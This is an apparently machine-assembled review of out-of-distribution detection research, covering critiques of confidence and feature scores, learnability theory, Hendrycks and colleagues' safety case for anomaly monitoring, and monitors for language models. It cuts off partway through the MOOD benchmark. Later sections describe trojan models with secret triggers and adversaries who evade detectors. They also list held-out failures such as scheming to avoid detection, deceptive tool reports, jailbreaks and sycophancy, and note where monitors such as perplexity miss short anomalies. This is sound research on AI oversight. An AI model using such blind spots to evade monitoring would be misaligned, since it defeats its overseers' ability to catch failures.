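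An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. A confidence score such as MSP measures the network's uncertainty about which known label to assign, and a feature score such as the Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Uncertainty and distance both tend to rise with novelty, so the detectors often work. Li and colleagues argue that either can also be high for a familiar input or low for a novel one, and that ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

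Li and colleagues' simplest example is a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. When they gave it pictures of dogs, it confidently labelled many of them as trucks. Its confidence on dogs had almost the same distribution as its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. The network had only needed to learn features that distinguish trucks from cars, and the dogs happened to have some of the truck features.

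### Uncertainty about the label

The opposite error occurs when a normal image is hard to label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all ImageNet classes, and a good classifier will divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with several valid labels, then tested whether confidence scores could distinguish them from photographs of ImageNet-OOD's new classes. The AUROC was only about 60%.

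These photographs are a subset chosen to be difficult. In the tests described earlier, MSP averaged about 80% against the same outliers when the normal data were ordinary ImageNet pictures. Confidence is therefore a usable proxy on average, but cluttered or ambiguous pictures cause a disproportionate share of its false alarms.

Networks can also assign high confidence to a label when they should not. On images of striped textures, every confidence score Li and colleagues tried did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. Larger networks did better but still missed many outliers. On ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit missed 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 model.

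The evidence from text is weaker. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detection based on confidence scores failed to flag 95 to 96% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions, which is what guessing would give. But that dataset uses the same three labels, so the model may have been confident because its answers were right. A second dataset, adapted from questions about Wikipedia, is a clearer change of task, and detection failed to flag 83 to 88% of its examples.

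Existing detectors also have difficulty separating misclassified normal images from OOD ones, which *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) calls an overlooked limitation. For classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this difficulty to a group of low-confidence mistakes whose scores overlap with those of outliers. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels can make a classifier more accurate without removing this overlap.

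### Features the classifier never needed

Feature scores fail when the network gives known and unknown objects the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

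A three-class network is an extreme case, since nothing in its training required it to tell cats from dogs. An ImageNet classifier has far more classes to tell apart and learns more varied features. But as described earlier, even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, a linear classifier whose training included the outliers had an AUROC below 95% on ImageNet-OOD. This means it wrongly ranked more than one in 20 pairs of in-distribution and outlier images.

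Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call this error irreducible. If normal features formed a ring around the outliers, a linear probe could not separate the two, but a curved boundary could. The probe also uses only one set of features per network, and earlier layers may retain details that the last layer discards.

Li and colleagues also found that most directions in feature space are irrelevant to any given set of outliers and add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But they could choose those directions only by using the outliers, and the choice did not carry over to other outliers. The 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance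 and ViM are meant to find the useful directions from normal data alone, but with vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD they improved little or not at all on the plain Mahalanobis distance.

Better classifiers generally make better detectors, but only up to a point. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC rose almost in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Beyond that, the results varied more. Some of the best networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, so the overlap objection applies to them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Averaged over 21 detectors, detection performance rose with accuracy and then fell.

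### Ensembles, extra classes and outliers

One popular way to try to make a classifier express more doubt about unfamiliar inputs is to measure its epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from having limited training data. Researchers often estimate this by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as normal data accumulates, even though unfamiliar inputs do not become less common. In a test with three classes, adding training data made this kind of detector worse, until it was about as good as a single network.

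That test varied only a final linear layer, which has few enough parameters for a large dataset to determine them. A full network has many parameter settings that agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs, so that disagreement may remain even with a large dataset. The experiment shows only that epistemic uncertainty can fail as a measure of novelty.

Adding a class for "anything else" changes the question the classifier is trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. *AP-OOD* (2026), which trains text detectors with auxiliary outliers, acknowledges that it is hard to find outliers that fully represent those met in use. The 2018 outlier exposure experiments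 used a far broader collection of outliers than cups and skyscrapers, so Li and colleagues' test is weak evidence of how well that method generalises.

Outlier exposure trains a network on the right question, but only for one collection of outliers, and it mixes the answer with uncertainty about the label. In the formula that Bitterwolf and colleagues derived, the ideal network's confidence depends directly on the probability that an input came from the normal data and not from the training outliers. Li and colleagues also argue that outlier exposure leaves the basic problem in place because the network can still choose only among the known classes, but their argument overlooks this effect of the penalty.

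The loss of over 10% in accuracy under covariate shift, described earlier, is a more practical concern. Li and colleagues measured it on deliberately damaged pictures and on pictures of similar objects from other collections. For an operator who needs the system to work in fog or with a new camera, this loss could do more harm than missed outliers. The result comes from networks trained with outliers for all 100 epochs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues mostly added outliers for a few final epochs. Li and colleagues did not test whether that shorter training causes the same loss.

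### What a density leaves out

A generative model does estimate the distribution of the normal data, so it may seem to avoid the whole objection. The extended paper replies that the normal distribution is only half of what a detector needs. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are OOD, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{\pi\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid\text{ID})}$$

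The ranking of inputs depends on the ratio between the two densities, and a model of normal data supplies only one of them.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal inputs drawn from a Gaussian centred on 0 and outliers from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and achieves an AUROC of 85.5%. But nearly all the outliers are above 0, so the best detector flags only large numbers, with an AUROC of 92.1%. A Gaussian model centred at −100 would rank inputs the same way as the best detector, although it would describe the normal data very badly.

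The same conflict appears in real networks. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance and replaced its covariance step by step with the identity matrix. At every step, the model fit in-distribution ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Flow models trained on celebrity faces also became worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images once their likelihoods on faces passed a certain level. A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct from noisy copies despite never having trained on them.

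A density model can also accurately capture differences that are irrelevant to anomaly detection. Suppose the normal data is half dogs and half cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, even though both are normal. To avoid this, someone has to decide which differences should affect the anomaly score.

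Typicality tests similarly require choosing what to measure. A test that measures distance from the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian flags the centre itself as abnormal, as in the earlier example, but one that measures the average of the coordinates does not, because that average is close to zero for nearly every sample.

### Novel inputs or wrong answers?

Li and colleagues want detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, doubt that this is the right goal for a runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while a system is in use. They argue that such a monitor should stop wrong predictions, whatever the source of the input. They define a model's scope as the inputs it gets right,

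$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside this scope. The table shows how it differs from a perfect novelty detector for a classifier of cats and dogs.

| Input and prediction | Novelty detector | Error monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a dog, labelled "dog" | accepts | accepts |
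| Clear photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | accepts | rejects |
| Overexposed dog, labelled "dog" | depends on the definition | accepts |
| Frog, labelled "dog" | rejects | rejects |

To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true source of every image. They ran it with two types of network on 27 OOD datasets made from new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. In most tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on normal images. It missed a larger share in the other tests, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

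Even the 7% figure is probably too favorable to the detector, since it depends on how common new classes are. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of normal images wrong. If half of all inputs belong to new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 95% of the errors. If only one input in 1,000 belongs to a new class, the classifier makes about 50 errors on normal images for every input from a new class, and the same detector catches 2% of the errors.

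Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that a monitor's rank at detecting novelty did not reliably predict its rank at detecting errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead in detecting OOD inputs. Leaving misclassified training images out of the boxes raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with no clear increase in false alarms.

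As Guérin and colleagues acknowledge, Hendrycks and Gimpel covered both tasks in 2016, but they treated them as separate problems and did not ask whether one could stand in for the other. Later papers mostly reported only the OOD results while still describing the goal as preventing failures. According to Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, several groups each found that none of the newer scores they tested beat MSP at detecting failures.

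Judging monitors by errors has limits too. A lucky guess on an unfamiliar input counts as safe, although the classifier may get the next such input wrong. Measuring errors also requires the correct answers, which test sets have but a deployed system usually lacks. And some operators want to find new classes for reasons other than avoiding errors, such as collecting training data for them. The car and truck classifier fails by either standard, because it confidently gives the dog a wrong label.

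### When can a detector learn from normal data alone?

Some theorists have studied whether detection is possible in principle. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, consider a collection of situations, each with its own normal data and outliers. Detection is learnable for the collection if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

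$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

in every situation $D$. Here $S$ is a set of $n$ normal training examples, $R_D$ is the average error on a mixture of normal and OOD inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of detectors the algorithm can choose from. With enough normal data, the algorithm has to come close to the best available detector whatever the outliers turn out to be.

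No algorithm can always learn the best detector if normal inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose a fifth of normal inputs fall in some region, and half of all test inputs are outliers. If no outliers fall in the region, the best detector accepts everything there and makes no errors. If all outliers fall in the region, the best detector rejects everything there and is wrong on 10% of inputs, while accepting everything there would make it wrong on 50%. The training data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't use it to determine which detector is better.

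Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain impossible even when normal inputs and outliers never overlap. In that case, standard fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible CIFAR images, so the guarantee has little practical value. They also find that detection is learnable when outliers differ clearly from normal images in both content and style, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

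Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They allow the number of examples needed to vary from one situation to another instead of requiring a single number for all of them. Even then, detection isn't always learnable when normal data and outliers don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. But it is learnable if every outlier is more than some known distance $\tau$ from all possible normal inputs. A detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest, which is essentially the nearest-neighbour score with a fixed threshold. It never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the normal region. Detection is also learnable without a gap if either the normal data or the outliers have a sufficiently smooth density.

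These results fit the benchmarks, where detectors do much better on far-OOD inputs than on near-OOD ones. They also help show where Li and colleagues' objection applies. A detector cannot use a gap between dogs and cats in the original pictures if the classifier's features have removed it, as they did in the three-class network. The theorems do not rule out good results on particular kinds of outlier, because their standard is success in every situation in a collection.

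### One name for several kinds of shift

The theorems assume that every input is either normal or OOD, but it is often unclear which. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 pictures until a classifier's accuracy dropped by about 13%, though it was still above 80%, and it is hard to say whether those pictures are OOD. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), Farquhar and Gal warned that people may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when it holds only in limited cases. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and provide a template for stating which kinds of shift a study covers.

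New classes can be ambiguous too. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat has a new label but still fits the animal category. The same ambiguity could apply to Li and colleagues' network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its failure to detect dogs matters much more if the operator needs the "cat" label to apply only to cats than if the label can cover any animal.

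Benchmarks have since begun to separate the kinds of shift. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD, which has new classes photographed in the usual way, with ImageNet-R, which has known classes in unusual forms such as drawings. They used a separate network to measure how far the images were from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and grouped each dataset by that distance. At similar distances, the newer detectors responded more strongly to the unusual forms than to the new classes. Cleaner benchmarks therefore resolve much of the complaint about vague terms, but their results also support the claim that the scores measure something other than new classes.

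### Tests on documents and brain recordings

Some apparent detector failures are caused by flaws in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined a document classifier whose detector had an AUROC of 32.6% for memos, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark counted memos as OOD even though they were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as in-distribution. After Balachandran retrained the classifier without the memos, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

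Even so, across 19 corrected tests on text, documents and images, no detector trained only on normal data matched a linear probe trained with the true labels, which separated normal inputs from outliers with an AUROC of 87 to 100%. Balachandran regards this as the same gap that Li and colleagues found between their probe and the standard detectors. The network's responses contained the information needed to detect the outliers, but picking out the useful part required examples of the outliers.

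*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) is the most direct test of whether an imperfect proxy still helps. It used two clinical datasets of electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Each dataset covered more than 1,000 people. One task was to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, and the other was to distinguish healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Bomatter and Gouk altered the test recordings in ways that could happen by accident in a hospital, such as swapping electrodes, changing the sampling rate or applying the wrong filter.

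Four scores based on the classifier, including MSP and energy, largely failed to detect the altered recordings, as Li and colleagues would predict. Scores based on a generative model did considerably better, especially on the more severe changes. One of them, from *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), uses a model that converts normal data into Gaussian noise, then tests whether the model also converts a new input into something that looks like Gaussian noise. These results are a reason not to dismiss generative detectors as a whole. But the alterations were all covariate shifts that change the signal itself, so the results do not show that such detectors would recognise an unfamiliar disease.

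When Bomatter and Gouk instead measured how well the scores predicted the classifier's mistakes, both classifier-based and generative scores were useful. The classifier-based scores approximated the model's uncertainty, including on difficult recordings from the usual source, while the generative scores responded to unfamiliar data. Combining them gave a more robust safeguard than either alone.

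## Why was this work presented as safety monitoring, and has it been used that way?

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented their baseline as safety research. In the introduction to their 2016 paper, they warn that classifiers "often fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence. Their example is a medical model that confidently diagnoses difficult cases when it should flag them for a person. They worried that such misdiagnoses could also hold back the use of machine learning in medicine.

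They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and four others, to support the wider claim that AI safety depends on knowing when a model is wrong. One of the agenda's examples is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office, it might use cleaning materials that are far too harsh, or try to wash a pet with soap. Learned safety checks can fail in the same way, for example when a robot relies on its own vision system to judge whether a route is clear.

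The agenda's goals are for a model given unfamiliar data to often perform well anyway, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or request human input. The agenda lists anomaly detection among several potentially relevant research areas.

### From classifiers to advanced AI

Five years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and put anomaly detection under monitoring. They expect future operators of powerful AI may resemble the crews of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which manage dangerous systems with few catastrophes. Such crews need early warning of hazards, which anomaly detectors could provide. A detector could also detect people misusing an AI system in new ways, trigger a fail-safe and flag the case for a person.

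The paper refers only indirectly to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that this was deliberate because the authors wanted to avoid alienating machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks also called anomaly detection "an indispensable tool" for reducing existential risks from deceptive AI systems and engineered microorganisms.

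Hendrycks makes a narrower case in the introduction to his 2022 thesis. He treats anomaly detection as part of reliability, and says that detecting unfamiliar examples makes models safer to deploy because operators can flag those examples for human review or fall back on a fail-safe policy.

The same year, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, applied the argument to advanced AI. They start from a formula used in risk analysis:

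$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

Monitoring reduces exposure to hazards because a warning can come before a system drifts into a more dangerous state. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that anomaly detectors can help find AI systems that exploit a badly chosen objective, users who do weapons research, and unexpected abilities in models. They are more cautious about deception, which they write that detectors "could possibly" help reveal in the future.

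Hendrycks also co-wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes more ambitious possible uses. An "AI watchdog" would spot rogue AI systems well before they become unstoppable, and a detector would keep agents cautious by blocking unprecedented actions.

The 2016 detector tested whether a picture or text was unfamiliar to a classifier. The later watchdog would have to detect whether another AI system's behaviour was dangerous, and the image experiments provide no direct evidence that it could do this.

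### The argument step by step

The safety argument has four steps. The last column of the table covers the detection experiments by Hendrycks and co-authors.

| Step | What it assumes | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| New situations cause failures | Harmful mistakes happen mostly on unfamiliar inputs | In part |
| A detector notices the novelty | Unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones | Yes, extensively |
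| The system switches to a cautious policy or a person | A safe fallback exists, and there is time to use it | No |
| The response prevents harm | The policy or person does better than the model would have | No |

The evidence for the first step is mixed. In the 2016 speech tests, background noise more than doubled one network's errors but barely affected another's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, says more generally that a difference between training and deployment does not by itself prove failure. How much the difference matters depends on what has changed and how robust the system is.

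The third step raises problems that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* already treated as a separate question. Asking a person is the natural response to an alarm, but it may be unclear what to ask when a task has a complicated output, and in an emergency there may be no time. The paper also describes a robot helicopter that switches to a fixed collision-avoidance routine, such as climbing, whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Anomaly detectors are meant for situations the designers did not foresee, so it is much harder to choose a fallback that is safe in all of them. Stopping is usually safe for a warehouse robot, for example, but can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

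Weakness at any step limits how much harm monitoring can prevent. Suppose 60% of a system's harmful failures happen on unfamiliar inputs, a detector flags 80% of those, there is time to respond to 70% of the flagged cases, and the response works in 90% of them. Monitoring then prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 30%, of the harmful failures. A perfect detector would raise this only to about 38%.

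Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. They write that anomaly detection can increase this number. But gaining one full nine requires preventing 90% of the remaining failures. The chain above would take a system from 2 nines to about 2.2. Even if every step after the first were perfect, it would reach only 2.4, because 40% of the failures happen on familiar inputs.

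### Failures that look familiar

Some failures leave no trace in the input. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes distributional change as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)$$

The joint distribution is $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, so the correct answers can change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray meant pneumonia in 90% of the training cases. Then a new illness that causes the same shadow spreads, and the share falls to 50%. A model that always answers "pneumonia" for this shadow drops from 90% to 50% accuracy on these cases. A detector that examines only the X-rays cannot flag the problem, because they look as familiar as before.

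*Concrete Problems* similarly warns that many methods for dealing with new data assume that $P(y\mid x)$ stays fixed, which nobody can check without labels. The paper suggests estimating a model's error rate directly from unlabelled data, although this requires other assumptions, for example about how the errors are distributed. Such an estimate is closer to the error monitor that Guérin and colleagues recommend than to a novelty detector.

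One reply is that a detector does not have to catch everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe it as one layer of "defense in depth", in which other safeguards catch what it misses. *Unsolved Problems* also asks for better-calibrated models, which would help people recognise doubtful answers on familiar inputs. This is a reasonable defence of using detectors, but it leaves other safeguards to catch failures on inputs that look familiar.

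Harmful behaviour may also look ordinary. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that malicious users have an incentive to try new strategies, because known ones are easier to identify and prevent. But those users also have an incentive to make harmful requests look routine, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that such users may use machine learning to evade detection. The softmax baseline did far worse than guessing at detecting noise images that Hein and colleagues had altered to raise a network's confidence. According to the forum post, researchers have paid little attention to anomaly detection against an adversary.

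Deceptive AI systems could be even harder to detect. The post discusses "trojan" models, which behave normally until a secret trigger appears. A detector may find nothing unusual in their behaviour before then.

### Alarms that come too often or too late

Alarm fatigue sets in when operators receive so many false warnings that they start to ignore them. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and say useful detectors need a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Hendrycks and Mazeika list less alarm fatigue as a benefit of better detectors, which is plausible where a better detector replaces a worse one. But a new detector that flags 5% of normal inputs would make the problem worse, since hundreds of false alarms could accompany each real anomaly.

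*Unsolved Problems* proposes research on detectors that help explain where an anomaly came from and whether it is a hazard or a nuisance. Operators would need this information to choose a response, but the standard benchmarks score only detection.

The forum post also lists the objection that detecting a rogue model is useless once the model is "virtually unstoppable". Its authors leave most such criticisms unanswered, though elsewhere they stress that detection has to come early. Another objection they list is that detection protects people from a hazard but doesn't remove it. For example, a detector might expose a deceptive system without making it honest.

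### Would more capable models solve the problem anyway?

If detection improves automatically as models become more capable, research on it adds less to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared the ImageNet accuracy of various models with their anomaly detection performance. They found that the two were correlated in ordinary models, but that researchers could improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

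In the forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author answer the objection that more intelligent models will easily detect anomalies. They doubt that even a superintelligence could spot every rare disaster as it begins, or every malicious user with a new strategy. They also write that extrapolating accuracy to 100% "does not come close to solving anomaly detection", even in simple cases, and that some common training methods make detection worse, such as mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

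In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied this question for many other kinds of safety research. Hendrycks contributed the idea and made the main decisions about the paper's framing. For each safety benchmark, the researchers measured how closely models' ranking by safety score matched their ranking by general capability. When the match is close, a developer can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

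The paper by Ren and colleagues has no result for OOD detection. It leaves out anomaly detection and several other areas because those areas lacked "well-established preexisting benchmarks", although it cites the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark.

Its closest evidence concerns calibration on ImageNet, where the answer depended on the measure. Root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 15.2% with accuracy, while the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, had a correlation of 98.5%. Ren and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

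$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $a_c$ is its accuracy on answers given with that confidence. The first part is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0 + 0.24, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0 + 0.09, which is better although both are perfectly calibrated. The paper leaves open whether AUROC for OOD detection also partly measures general capability in a similar way.

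Ren and colleagues note that researchers commonly compare OOD detectors on the same model, which holds capability constant. They warn that such norms tend to weaken once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a more capable model is an easy way to raise the score.

In benchmarks, pretrained networks improved detection of near-OOD inputs more than new scores did, although overlap between the pretraining data and the test classes may explain part of this. But among the more accurate ImageNet networks, MSP's detection performance no longer closely followed accuracy, so greater accuracy alone does not seem to be enough to ensure better detection.

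### Proposed uses and documented ones

*Unsolved Problems*, *X-Risk Analysis* and the forum post propose many uses for anomaly detection but document no actual use. Hendrycks and colleagues name intrusion detection, malware detection and biosafety as settings that need more study. They also acknowledge that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise unfamiliar random noise as anomalous. The post suggests continually scanning hospitals for new pathogens, using detectors for images and genetic sequences. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that, in a future crisis, detection methods could be simple and reliable enough to include in regulation.

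Aviation and nuclear power appear in these works mainly as analogies. *Unsolved Problems* cites air traffic control and nuclear plants as examples of careful operation, and the post adds computer security centres and the human body as systems that rely on detecting anomalies. These examples support the idea that noticing unusual events early is generally useful, but they don't show that a neural network's anomaly score can provide early warning.

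Smyth, who worked on antenna monitoring, and Bomatter and Gouk, who worked on brain recordings, came closer to practical use, but they too tested only whether a detector could notice a problem. To show that monitoring made a system safer, an operator would also have to record how often the alarm went off, what people did in response, and how many accidents they prevented.

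## Does detecting unfamiliar inputs help to monitor language models?

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Few inputs are unlike everything in that collection. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of conversations to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and it learns most of what counts as acceptable behaviour at this stage. A strange conversation may resemble some of the pretraining text and still be unlike any of these conversations. A safety monitor therefore has to treat an input as unfamiliar when it is unlike the later training data, even if it resembles the pretraining text.

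A language model monitor also has to flag something different. An image detector flags objects that belong to none of a classifier's classes, but a chatbot has no set of classes. Its monitor has to flag harmful behaviour in a conversation, including the model's reply, and unfamiliar text is at best a sign of such behaviour.

### Pretraining and the text classifiers of 2020

Before chatbots became common, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining helps a text classifier detect unfamiliar text, in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They trained networks to judge whether film reviews were positive, then used negative MSP to detect text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts. The table gives averages over the five sources, and FPR95 is the share of film reviews wrongly flagged. The last four networks in the table are pretrained transformers.

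| Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (uses only word counts) | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| DistilBERT | 83.1% | 42.5% |
| BERT Base | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 88.7% | 43.0% |

Some of the older networks did worse than guessing. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about posts on subjects such as motorcycles than about film reviews. The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the improvement, because BERT trained on about 3 billion tokens and the GloVe word vectors on about 840 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that varied data and self-supervised training both helped. They also fairly called detection "still far from perfect", since even BERT Large wrongly flagged three in ten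 reviews.

The same paper found that pretrained transformers keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar text. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) disputed that broader claim. They compared ten models and found pretrained transformers less robust than older networks when some of the data was noisy.

### A benchmark of held-out failures

MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution, tests whether monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from their training. Another Berkeley group, with co-authors at Haize Labs and Google DeepMind, released it in May 2026. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note that it is hard to find a failure that is new to existing guard models, the classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe,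 because developers have already trained them on vast safety datasets. New failures in a public benchmark would probably end up in the training data for the next generation of guard models.

They therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot dialogues. One language model wrote replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was. The dataset leaves out seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the test.

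| Held-out failure | Conversations | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | Responds to prompts designed to defeat its safety training |
| Deceptive function calls, missing tools | 1,458 | Invents a tool, or reports success after an error |
| Deceptive function calls, hidden tool use | 1,488 | Uses a tool for a harmful purpose without telling the user |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | Writes code with security flaws |
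| Scheming | 1,006 | Reasons privately about a harmful goal and how to avoid detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Subtly pushes the user towards harmful choices |

The prompts differ from the training data in the first four. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training data, and only the reply is unusual.

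To verify that the failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the training and test data for each failure's defining property. It found the property in at least 92.8% of each test sample and in no more than 4% of each training sample, except that it judged 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations to be controlling. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. But controlling behavior is also the held-out failure that guard models catch most often, so it may be less new to them than the others.

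Each monitor gives a conversation $x$ a score $S(x)$, and its threshold $t$ satisfies

$$P\big(S(x) > t\big) = 0.01$$

for safe conversations from the same source as the training data. With 2,160 such conversations in the test, about 22 are false alarms. The result for each failure is the monitor's recall at that threshold.

### Two detectors and a weighted sum

The guard model in these tests is a pretrained language model fine-tuned to classify whole conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng and colleagues combined it with detectors that measure how unfamiliar a conversation is.

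The first uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds text hard to predict. For a conversation of $T$ tokens, the usual definition is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. If every token has a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate language model on the safe training conversations alone, so that it would predict familiar, safe exchanges well and others less well.

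Because perplexity averages over tokens, it is sensitive to an unusual style but not to a short unusual passage. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 50%. If the probability of five tokens drops to 1%, perplexity rises only from 2.0 to 2.2. If half the tokens drop to 10% instead, perplexity rises to 4.5. Feng and colleagues examined individual tokens and found that a flattering reply had many improbable ones, while a false report about a function call had very few.

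The second detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations and those from safe training conversations. It uses the final layer's activations at the last token, from which the guard model makes its decision. With these activations, the combined monitor's average recall was 44.8%, compared with 39.3 to 40.6% for five alternatives, such as averaging over all tokens or using the model before fine-tuning. The published comparison uses the held-out failures themselves, so the advantage may be somewhat smaller on new failures.

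The combined monitor multiplies the detector's score $U$ by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the guard model's score $G$:

$$S(x) = G(x) + \lambda\,U(x)$$

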